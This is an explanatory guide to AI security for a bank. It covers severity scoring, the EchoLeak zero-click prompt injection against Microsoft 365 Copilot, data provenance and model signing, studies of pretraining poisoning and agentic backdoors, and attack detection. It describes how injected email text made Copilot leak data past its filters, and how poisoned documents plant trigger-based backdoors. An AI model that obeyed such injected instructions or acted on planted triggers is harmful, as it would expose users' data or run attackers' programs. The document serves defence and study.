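CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works, such as one time in twenty. The closest is "attack complexity", which in version 3.1 can only be low or high. A prompt injection would get the same score whether the app allows three attempts or thousands.

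*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), written after a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, describes other ways that flaws in models differ from flaws in code. A flaw in a model may disappear when the model is next retrained, and a copy that another company has tuned may not have it. Retraining to remove the flaw can be expensive, and the new model may do worse on legitimate inputs. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera is altering an input, but few would call that an attack. The same question arises for the bank when a shopper splits a large purchase in two.

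Microsoft has tried to adapt its "bug bar", the list it uses to decide how urgently to fix a reported flaw, to machine learning. A supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describes nine threats, with examples of the business harm. In one example, a company trains a model on data from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and poisons the data. The bank is in a very similar position with its merchant feed.

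For severity levels, the supplement refers readers to a later classification, which Microsoft announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). There Microsoft rates an attack mainly by what it achieves:

- Prompt injection is Critical if it steals another user's data or acts in that user's name without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click. If it only changes the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately. Evasion has the same levels.
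- Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker.
- Copying a confidential model is Critical.
- Membership inference is Moderate at most.
- Extracting the system prompt is out of scope.

This scheme classes the bank's false phone number as a content issue, although a customer could lose their life savings because of it. The same injection becomes Critical once the assistant can make transfers. The classification therefore reflects the change in the bank's ranking, but the bank would have to add a level for harm caused by a person believing the answer.

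Microsoft's classification addresses uncertain success only for attacks that infer hidden information, which don't count unless the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence. For other attacks, Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation but gives no threshold.

*CORTEX* (2025) sorts AI failures into 29 groups, drawing on more than 1,200 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It calculates its score by first multiplying likelihood by impact. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a CVSS-like scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale.

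### What practitioners feared and what they saw

Any score that includes likelihood needs some evidence of how often attacks occur. The early studies asked practitioners.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and only two chose adversarial examples (evasion), the attack that researchers had studied most. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" next to phishing and malware. In the detailed results, 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools, with three government bodies left out because they did not answer satisfactorily. The figure often quoted from the study is 25 of 28. The study measured worry and readiness, and did not count attacks.

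*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 practitioners about attacks, and 17.3% said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Asked for details, most described something else, such as a data breach or hijacked computing power, or gave too little detail to classify. Only five replies (3.6%) described adversarial machine learning. Three of these were evasion, and the respondents who reported the two cases involving self-driving vehicles doubted that anyone had acted on purpose.

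The other two were cases of poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. The bank's own staff label payments every week, and an analyst who thinks only of outside hackers would overlook them as a possible threat.

Even in a random sample, five replies would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities. They also asked whether people had ever seen a circumvention, so the result cannot be converted into attacks per year. Of the respondents, 17.2% rated their chance of an attack within twelve months as high or very high, and about half rated it low or very low.

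### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many evasion attacks in research papers use the gradient of the model's score, which is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. An attacker can use it to work out which inputs to adjust and in which direction. For the bank's simplified fraud score, the gradient is the fifty weights.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small part of the remainder and found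 simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which leaves out people's time. A thief probing a bank's classifier would count the hours spent and the stolen cards used.

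The evidence comes from samples that puzzled a detector, so it would miss the best attacks, because the detector would have confidently labelled any page that fooled it completely as safe. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, but it cites the earlier paper for the lack of real cases, so it adds little on that point.

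For the fraud classifier, the argument is still a good reason to worry first about thieves who guess at transaction amounts and times, and later about attackers who compute gradients. It doesn't apply to the assistant, because prompt injection doesn't require gradients and anyone who can write a persuasive sentence can attempt it.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented enterprise case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching an employee's emails, files and chats, much as the bank's assistant searches its retrieval store. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

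In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot. It began with an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for the model. When an employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's internal documents, and the model followed the instructions. It put the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the researchers' server. Security people call the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

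The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's relevant defences: a classifier meant to catch injected prompts, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved sites for images. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

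Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring, deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

The only people known to have stolen data this way are the researchers who were testing it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that its target was a live product. Aim Security, which sells protection against such attacks, had a commercial interest in the exploit being described as the first. In its maturity ratings, MITRE calls a technique Demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.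 On the public evidence, EchoLeak is a demonstration, but a serious one, because a criminal would have needed only an email account and as much ingenuity as the researchers.

Official bodies disagreed about the severity of the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVSS score of 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the damage stays within the flawed component and that the attacker alters nothing. If an analyst instead assumes that the damage spreads to other components and that the attacker can alter a little data, the formula gives 9.3. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether the company's files count as part of the same component as Copilot.

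The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed each question separately. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records its answers as no known exploitation, an attack that criminals could automate, and total technical impact. The bank would learn more from these answers than from either score.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another zero-click flaw in Copilot, scored 9.3 and rated Critical. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists one that needs some user action, scored 7.1 and rated Important. Neither entry records any exploitation. A separate forecasting system put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.5% for the first flaw and 0.4% for the second, so their expected likelihood was almost the same despite the large difference in severity. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not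 a problem one can "solve" and then move on from.

### Newer counts

The public collections are growing. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies in October 2025, and EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, has since counted 57. But MITRE (2026) has also been working to speed up incident reporting, which would raise the number even if attackers' behaviour did not change.

Not all the cases are crimes, either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and found that some were the work of academics who meant no harm. Collections of threats draw even more heavily on research. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, assembled 93 threats, with 55 from academic papers, 26 from ATLAS and 12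 from the AI Incident Database.

Google instead looked for attacks before anyone reported them, by searching an archive of public web pages for known forms of prompt injection. The archive covers two to three billion pages a month and excludes social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that most of the injections were pranks, harmless guidance, or attempts to keep AI agents away or improve search rankings. Some were malicious, including commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, though Google thought that attack unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

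The scan is better evidence of criminal interest than a list of case studies because the researchers examined the same kind of material several times. However, it counts hostile pages rather than successful attacks, and a hostile page does no harm if no assistant reads it. The scan would also miss any injection written in a form that Google did not already know.

### Ranking without an attack rate

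An attack rate is the number of attacks divided by the number of systems exposed to them. Incident collections record some of the attacks but don't count the exposed systems. The number of ATLAS case studies grew by 73% between the two counts. If the number of companies running AI assistants doubled over the same period, the cases per company fell by about 14%. Nobody keeps the exposure figure needed to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

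The bank's own record is not much more informative. Suppose it has run the assistant for a year and found no injections. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that is consistent with an expected number of up to about three injections that year, or about thirty if the bank would have noticed only one in ten.

The case for ranking threats by consequence is that the bank can work out the worst result of a hijacked assistant from its diagram and the limits on the assistant's tools, without knowing anything about criminals. That estimate also lasts longer than an estimate of likelihood, because a new technique can make an attack easy overnight, while the most the assistant can transfer changes only when the bank changes the limit.

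Consequence alone, though, is a poor guide. An imaginative team can think of a catastrophe for every row of the table, and then every threat ranks equally high. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that developers will not, and need not, build defences against attacks that are unlikely to happen. They suggest comparing costs instead, because an attacker picks the cheapest route to the money and a defender should look for that route first. Participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop likewise expected attacks to be most common where attackers can profit from beating a model, as they plainly can with a fraud classifier.

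A team can combine the two approaches by first dropping threats that require more access or money than any plausible attacker has, then ranking the rest by damage and reversibility. Neither step requires knowing how often attacks occur. Incident evidence can break ties. A confirmed criminal case should move a threat up immediately, but the absence of such cases is a weak reason to move one down.

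The bank can measure the rate of a few threats itself. It holds every payment reference that its customers receive, so it can search them for text that reads like an instruction to an assistant and divide the number of matches by the total. Like Google's scan, the search will find only the phrasings someone thought to look for. But it takes little effort, and the bank can run it before deciding whether to let the assistant move money.

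## Tracing data and models to their sources

The bank needs data lineage to trace bad data to the day it entered. Data lineage, often called provenance, is the record of where data came from, what happened to it, and which models or outputs used it. Staff have to keep this record as they work because they can seldom reconstruct it later. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes provenance as underused in machine learning, partly because the benefits arrive late and developers may not see them.

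### What the record holds

The same nine fields work for a dataset, a model and a document in the retrieval store. The table shows what the bank might record for the training data it saved on 8 March 2026, for version 12 of the fraud classifier (v12), and for one help page.

| Field | Training data, 8 March | Classifier v12 | Help page on fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Card payments, merchant feed, staff labels | Training data of 8 March | The bank's price list |
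| Time | Arrival of each delivery | Start and end of training | Date of the edit |
| Supplier | Merchant-data company; the bank | The bank's fraud team | The bank's fees team |
| Transformation | Joining the feed to the payments | Training, with its settings | Splitting the page into passages |
| Labeller | Employee who marked each payment | Same as the training data | None |
| Hash | One per delivery, one for the whole | One per model file | One per passage |
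| Code version | Joining program | Training program | Splitting program |
| Approver | Data manager | Head of fraud models | Second employee who checked the edit |
| Destination | v12 | Live scoring from 8 March | Answers that used a passage |

Investigators can use each field to answer a question during an incident. If an employee is found to have mislabelled payments on purpose, the bank can use the labeller field to find everything else that employee labelled. If someone plants a false fee on a help page, the bank can use the destination field to list the customers who received it. The destination field is easy to leave out because nobody needs it when the record is made.

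Software can fill in much of the table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two open-source tools that are often used together. DVC ties each saved version of the code to the exact bytes of every input, and MLflow logs the settings and results of each training run.

### Hashes and ledgers

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it impractical to create another file with the same hash. The bank can hash the merchant feed on arrival and again before training, and if the two hashes match, nobody changed the file in between.

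This fails if an intruder can edit both the file and the stored hash. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends keeping the record in a signed ledger that accepts new entries but no edits. A common way to build one is to hash each entry together with the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Rewriting the entry for 3 March changes its hash and every later hash. The bank can detect this if it keeps a copy of the latest hash where the ledger's administrators cannot reach it.

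NSA and its partners also want whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision, and want lasting changes stored as new entries. Before each training run, the team should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit the data.

### Signing a model

A digital signature ties a file to a person or a system. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

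A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights and the settings, and separate signatures for each would be easy to mix up. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry alliance, therefore recommends one signature for the whole collection:

1. The training system hashes every file in the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, using a fixed format so that the same contents always produce the same text.
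3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature beside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the bank's scoring system checks that it trusts the signer and that the signature is valid.
5. It hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and rejects the model unless they all match.

The bank should sign the model as soon as training ends. If it waits until release, an insider could swap the files first, and the bank would sign the wrong model. For a similar reason, the bank should check the signature as close as possible to the moment of use.

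Signatures can cover more than hashes. The bank's training system could sign a statement that v12's files have certain hashes, another that it made v12 by running a particular program on the 8 March data, and a third that v12 caught 94% of the fraud in a standard test. The Coalition for Secure AI calls these integrity, provenance and property claims. All three could be true of a model with a backdoor. The provenance claim is still the most useful in an investigation, because it connects the model to its data.

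The Coalition for Secure AI suggests adopting all this in stages. A company first signs its model files, then links each model's signature to the signatures of the data and models used to build it, and finally sets rules that automatically reject models whose claims are missing or unacceptable. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, using a format from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. But when OpenSSF released the format, it listed training-data sources among the details to add later.

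The coalition exaggerates when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signed record could equally help a customer's lawyer prove that the bank trained its classifier on a feed nobody had checked.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. When a supplier announces a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its programs contain it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from several other countries, sets out what an SBOM for any software should contain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional entries.

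In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a set of voluntary entries for an AI system's bill of materials. It sorts them into seven groups, covering the bill itself, the system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

To write a bill of materials for the fraud classifier, the bank's team would first list its parts, including the model, datasets and software libraries. They would record each model's name, version, producer and hash, then describe how the parts relate, for instance that one model is a fine-tuned copy of another. They would then date and sign the bill, and issue a new one whenever the system changed.

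A classifier that changes every week needs a new bill of materials every week, with enough detail to tell one version from the next. If the bill identified the merchant feed only by supplier and product, it would be the same for models trained before and after an attack. Including a hash of each delivery would distinguish them.

The assistant's bill of materials would have gaps, because the bank has never seen the provider's weights and cannot hash them. Where a producer gives no version number, the G7 group advises recording it as unknown. The G7 entry on how the system uses data is still worth raising with the provider, because it can cover whether the provider uses what customers type to improve its model.

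### Searching forward and backward

The bank can treat its lineage records as a directed graph, a set of items joined by arrows. Each delivery, dataset, model version and output is an item, with an arrow running from it to anything made with it. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for such graphs. In PROV's terms, a training run "used" a dataset and generated a model. PROV's arrows point the other way, from product to source, but a program can follow them in either direction.

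The graph has no loops as long as every version is a separate item. The classifier's decisions influence later training because they affect which payments go through and which ones staff mark as fraud. But v12's decisions can only influence data that the bank saves after v12 goes into service.

A forward search starts from a bad source and finds everything it may have affected:

1. Mark the bad source and put it on a list.
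2. Take an item off the list and follow each arrow leading out of it. Mark any unmarked item at the other end and add it to the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty. The marked items are the ones to check.

A backward search starts from a failing model and finds the sources that could be to blame:

1. Mark the failing model and put it on a list.
2. Take an item off the list and follow each arrow leading into it, back to where the arrow starts. Mark any unmarked item there and add it to the list.
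3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.
4. If an earlier version does not have the fault, run the same search from that version and cross off everything it reaches.

If A(m) is the set of everything that went into model m, the last step is a subtraction:

suspects = A(failing model) − A(healthy model)

Each search handles an item only once, so it is fast even on a large graph. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a working system, ProvDB, that keeps the graph in a database and can look up which version of a dataset trained a model. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes working medical systems in which an auditor can also look up who approved each step. Google (2025) hopes that tamper-proof records of this sort will automate "a significant fraction" of incident response after a compromise. The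 tracing is easy to automate, but a person still has to decide what to do with a suspect model that is scoring live payments.

### The altered merchant feed

On Tuesday 3 March 2026, a corrupt employee at the merchant-data supplier assigns a rare category code to several hundred shops. The false codes reach the bank in that morning's delivery and every later one. The supplier discovers the change on Tuesday 31 March and tells the bank the same day.

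Every Sunday, the bank saves a snapshot of its training data and trains a new classifier on it. The snapshots are cumulative, so each one contains everything in the last one plus the new week's data. A forward search from the delivery of 3 March gives this result:

| Snapshot | Contains the false codes? | Classifier trained on it | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No | v11 | 1–8 March |
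| 8 March | Yes | v12 | 8–15 March |
| 15 March | Yes | v13 | 15–22 March |
| 22 March | Yes | v14 | 22–29 March |
| 29 March | Yes | v15 | From 29 March |

The last clean version is v11. Because the snapshots are cumulative, v13, v14 and v15 would be affected even if the supplier had corrected its feed on 9 March. Separate weekly snapshots would have limited the damage to v12, unless the bank started each week's training from the previous week's weights. In that case the graph would need an arrow from each model to the next.

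The search also covers some of v11's scores. When a payment arrives, the classifier looks up the shop in the current feed, so from 3 to 8 March v11 used false codes. It had not learned to treat the rare code as a sign of safety, so it probably made few extra mistakes, but the bank should check those payments too.

A forward search finds everything the bad data could have affected, which is usually more than it did affect. With one lineage record per file, the whole snapshot of 8 March is suspect. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* proposes tracking individual data records, which would let the bank pick out the rows for the several hundred shops and keep the rest, but the bank would have far more lineage to store.

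Now suppose the supplier never notices, and cardholders complain in late March about a shop whose payments v14 let through. The bank runs those payments through its stored models. v12 and v13 approve them too, but v11 blocks them. The bank then subtracts everything that went into v11 from everything that went into v12, which leaves:

- the seven feed deliveries of 2 to 8 March;
- the week's payments;
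- the labels that staff added that week;
- any changes to the training program.

An analyst who compares each delivery with the one before would see several hundred shops change category on 3 March.

If the bank had overwritten each snapshot with the next, only the 29 March file would be left. The bank could still go back to v11 if it had kept the weights, but it could not examine v11's training data or use it to train a new model. The shops' original codes might also be gone if each delivery replaced the old values, and the bank would have to ask the supplier for them. Nor could the bank check the supplier's account of the dates. If the employee had really started on 24 February, v11 would be poisoned too, and the bank would have no earlier snapshot to show it. The ledger would still hold the hash of the 1 March snapshot, which could not be used to rebuild the file but could confirm that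 any backup found later was genuine.

The bank can keep every snapshot without using much space if it stores each delivery once and defines a snapshot as a list of deliveries and their hashes. It cannot keep customers' payment records forever, and the NSA and its partners accept that some older material has to be discarded. But the bank should keep snapshots for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. In this case, the attack went unnoticed for four weeks.

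### How little poison is enough

The assistant's language model learned from far more text than the bank's classifier did, and much of it probably came from the public web. The NSA guidance recounts two attacks on web data that researchers described in 2023. One, called split-view poisoning, targets large image collections that are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there. Buying enough addresses to do damage costs about $1,000 for many collections and $60 for some.

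The other attack, frontrunning, targets sites such as Wikipedia that publish copies of their pages at known times. The attacker edits a page just before the site copies it, so volunteers have no time to undo the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning but not frontrunning. If the curator of an image collection publishes a hash of every picture, a picture swapped later fails the check. A frontrunning attacker changes the page before anyone hashes it, so the poisoned copy passes.

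Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each consisting of an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

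The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, an attacker would have had to plant about 600 times as much text. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

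The backdoor in the study made the model write gibberish, a simple behaviour that the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release, and in a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The figure of 250 also does not apply to the bank's fraud classifier, which is a different kind of model and learns from payments.

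The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing so by posting comments on web pages. Of about 182,000 pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Around 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor material. Together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. This would be laborious by hand but feasible with a program. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and they tested one set of filters, so a particular company's rate could be quite different.

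Researchers trained models on data that included text favouring one brand over another. In their largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the attacker's brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned model's preference for that brand was less than three percentage points above a clean model's. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour when they trained models to type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents, again 0.1% of the pretraining text, read like routine technical notes and linked a certain kind of folder name to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. All later training used clean data. Given 32 tries at each test request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued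 the command at least once on 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

Less poison worked much less well. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough for gibberish, while 2,500 barely work for a harmful command. The two 2026 studies also differ in too many ways to show whether larger models are generally better or worse at overcoming the effects of poisoning. The share of poison may still matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's general quality on clean text falls as the share rises, though it did not measure backdoors.

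The failure at 100 documents shows that the backward search can miss poison, because a model may contain some but not yet enough to misbehave. If a fraudster adds a little every week, several weeks of poisoned data may precede the first version that misbehaves. Subtracting the last healthy version's data would then clear all of those weeks except the most recent. The bank should start with the remaining suspect records, then examine similar records from earlier weeks.

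### Where the trail runs out

The supplier's signature on its feed, the snapshot's hash and v12's manifest would not have revealed the false codes, because these checks show that a file is unchanged but not that it was clean to begin with. When Google (2023) promoted model signing, it wrote that a signature "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model. Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a model came from a stated dataset and procedure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about the data. v12 would pass a check of this kind too, since the bank did train it on the snapshot of 8 March.

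The bank can trace the assistant's answers back only as far as the provider. It can see which version of the model wrote an answer, but not what data the model was trained on. NSA and its partners say that developers of such models should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and they advise caution with a model that lacks this assurance. This certification doesn't rule out compromised data that the developer failed to detect. The poisoned notes in Hu and colleagues' experiment looked like ordinary documentation, so a provider could miss similar notes and certify its data in good faith.

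The bank can still record the provider's name, the model version given in each reply, the dates of use and the results of its own tests. If the provider later admits that a version was poisoned, a forward search from that version will find the answers it produced and the customers who read them.

Data also flows from the bank to the provider. Each prompt may contain a customer's question, recent transactions and any text a stranger typed into a payment reference. If the contract allows the provider to train on prompts, the stranger's text could be used to train a later model, and the bank's graph would show only that the text left the bank. The bank can ask for a clause that forbids such training and keep its own record of what it sent.

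The bank also trains its models on outsiders' behaviour. Tracing purchases at the fraudster's apparently legitimate shop to their source would reveal nothing wrong, so the bank would have to look for statistical signs of poisoning instead.

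## Detecting an attack and telling it from a malfunction

Lineage records show where a model came from. To detect an attack on a model in use, the bank also needs telemetry, the logs and measurements its systems produce as they run.

### What to log

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists fields that a company should record whenever someone uses a model. Each field can help reveal certain attacks.

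| Field | Attacks it can reveal | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Prompt injection; attempts to extract data | A payment reference that reads like an instruction |
| Output text | Leaks; answers an attacker has shaped | A phone number that is not the bank's |
| Model name and version | A swapped or unauthorised model | Replies from a version the bank never tested |
| Retrieved documents | A poisoned retrieval store | The same help page behind every wrong answer |
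| Tool calls | Misuse of tools; data theft | A request for an account that does not match the login |
| Identity, time and session identifier | Attacks spread over several steps or systems | One login behind hundreds of chats |
| Token usage (length of text) and response time | Bulk copying; floods of costly questions | Very long questions all night |
| Confidence score | Evasion | Many payments that score just under 0.6 |
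| Drift measures | Poisoning | A jump in one merchant category |

Most attacks show up in only a few of these fields. When a stranger sends a customer a penny with hostile text in the payment reference, the tool call looks normal because the customer did ask about recent payments, and the retrieved documents and model version look normal too. Only the prompt and the answer show anything wrong, so the bank has to log the full prompt that its software sends to the provider. If it logged only what the customer typed, investigators would see a harmless question followed by a strange answer.

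CoSAI wrote its framework for language models and agents, so the bank needs its own list of what to log for the fraud classifier. It should log the fifty figures as they stood when the payment arrived, the score, the model version, the decision and, later, whether the payment turned out to be fraud. Looking the figures up afterwards could give different values, because the merchant feed changes every day.

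### The privacy cost of storing prompts

CoSAI tells companies to put privacy controls on prompt logs but gives little detail. The assistant's log would hold customers' questions next to their balances and purchases. Customers also type information that nobody asked for, such as a password or a diagnosis that explains a missed payment. The bank can reduce the privacy risk in several ways, but most of them destroy some evidence.

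- Masking: software replaces names, account numbers and phone numbers with placeholders. This would also hide the attacker's phone number, so the bank should mask only numbers that belong to its customers.
- Sampling: the bank keeps 1% of prompts. If an attacker made 50 successful injections, the chance of having kept even one would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).
- Early deletion: the bank deletes the text after a month and keeps the other fields. Investigators of an older attack would know who used the assistant and when, but not what the model read.
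- Restricted access: the bank encrypts the text and requires two people to open it. This preserves the evidence but slows the investigation.

CoSAI advises companies to decide, when they design the system, how long to keep data. For the bank, restricting access to the data and deleting it after a few months is probably the best compromise, since the altered merchant feed alone went unnoticed for four weeks.

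### Drift statistics

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs compared with a baseline. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts payments into bands, then compares each band's share of payments now (a) with its share in the baseline (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Suppose 90% of payments normally score below 0.3 and 10% score higher. This week the shares are 93% and 7%:

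(0.93 − 0.90) ln(0.93/0.90) + (0.07 − 0.10) ln(0.07/0.10) ≈ 0.001 + 0.011 = 0.012

The usual rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when the index reaches 0.1. If the bank handles a million payments a week, 30,000 of them have moved into the low band, yet the index is still far below that level. Even shares of 97% and 3% would give only 0.09. A gang that slips a few hundred payments past the classifier barely changes the index.

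The index would also have missed the corrupt employee's false category codes. If the rare code went from 0.1% of payments to 0.5%, the PSI would be only about 0.006. A ratio would show that the code had become five times as common, so the bank should track small groups separately. But small groups are noisy. With ten bands and only 100 payments in the current sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so there would be regular false alarms.

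When the alarm does go off, it shows that something has changed, but not why. CoSAI lists both poisoning and ordinary changes in the environment as possible causes of the same drift. For example, December shopping alone would move most of the bank's figures.

### Repeated probing

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier usually has to try many similar inputs and watch the results. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes storing past queries and looking for sequences that seem aimed at evasion. It also describes query blinding, a way round its own defence.

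*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes two related methods. Blacklight turns each query into a set of short fingerprints and looks for overlaps. Boundary detection flags accounts that send many queries close to the line between two answers, which at the bank means payments that score close to 0.6. Methods that look for similar queries can raise false alarms over harmless ones, such as successive stills from a security camera. At the bank, commuters who buy the same train ticket every morning would also cause false alarms. The weakness of boundary detection is that an attacker whose queries are already near the line has probably almost succeeded.

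A gang with 200 stolen cards can also make each attempt from a different account, so no single account looks odd and the defender has to examine many accounts together. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) took batches of 1,500 queries sent to a language model and compared them with earlier, harmless batches. Their test adds the average similarity within the new batch to the average similarity within the earlier one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result should be close to zero if both batches come from the same kind of user. The test raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries, but only 59% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks.

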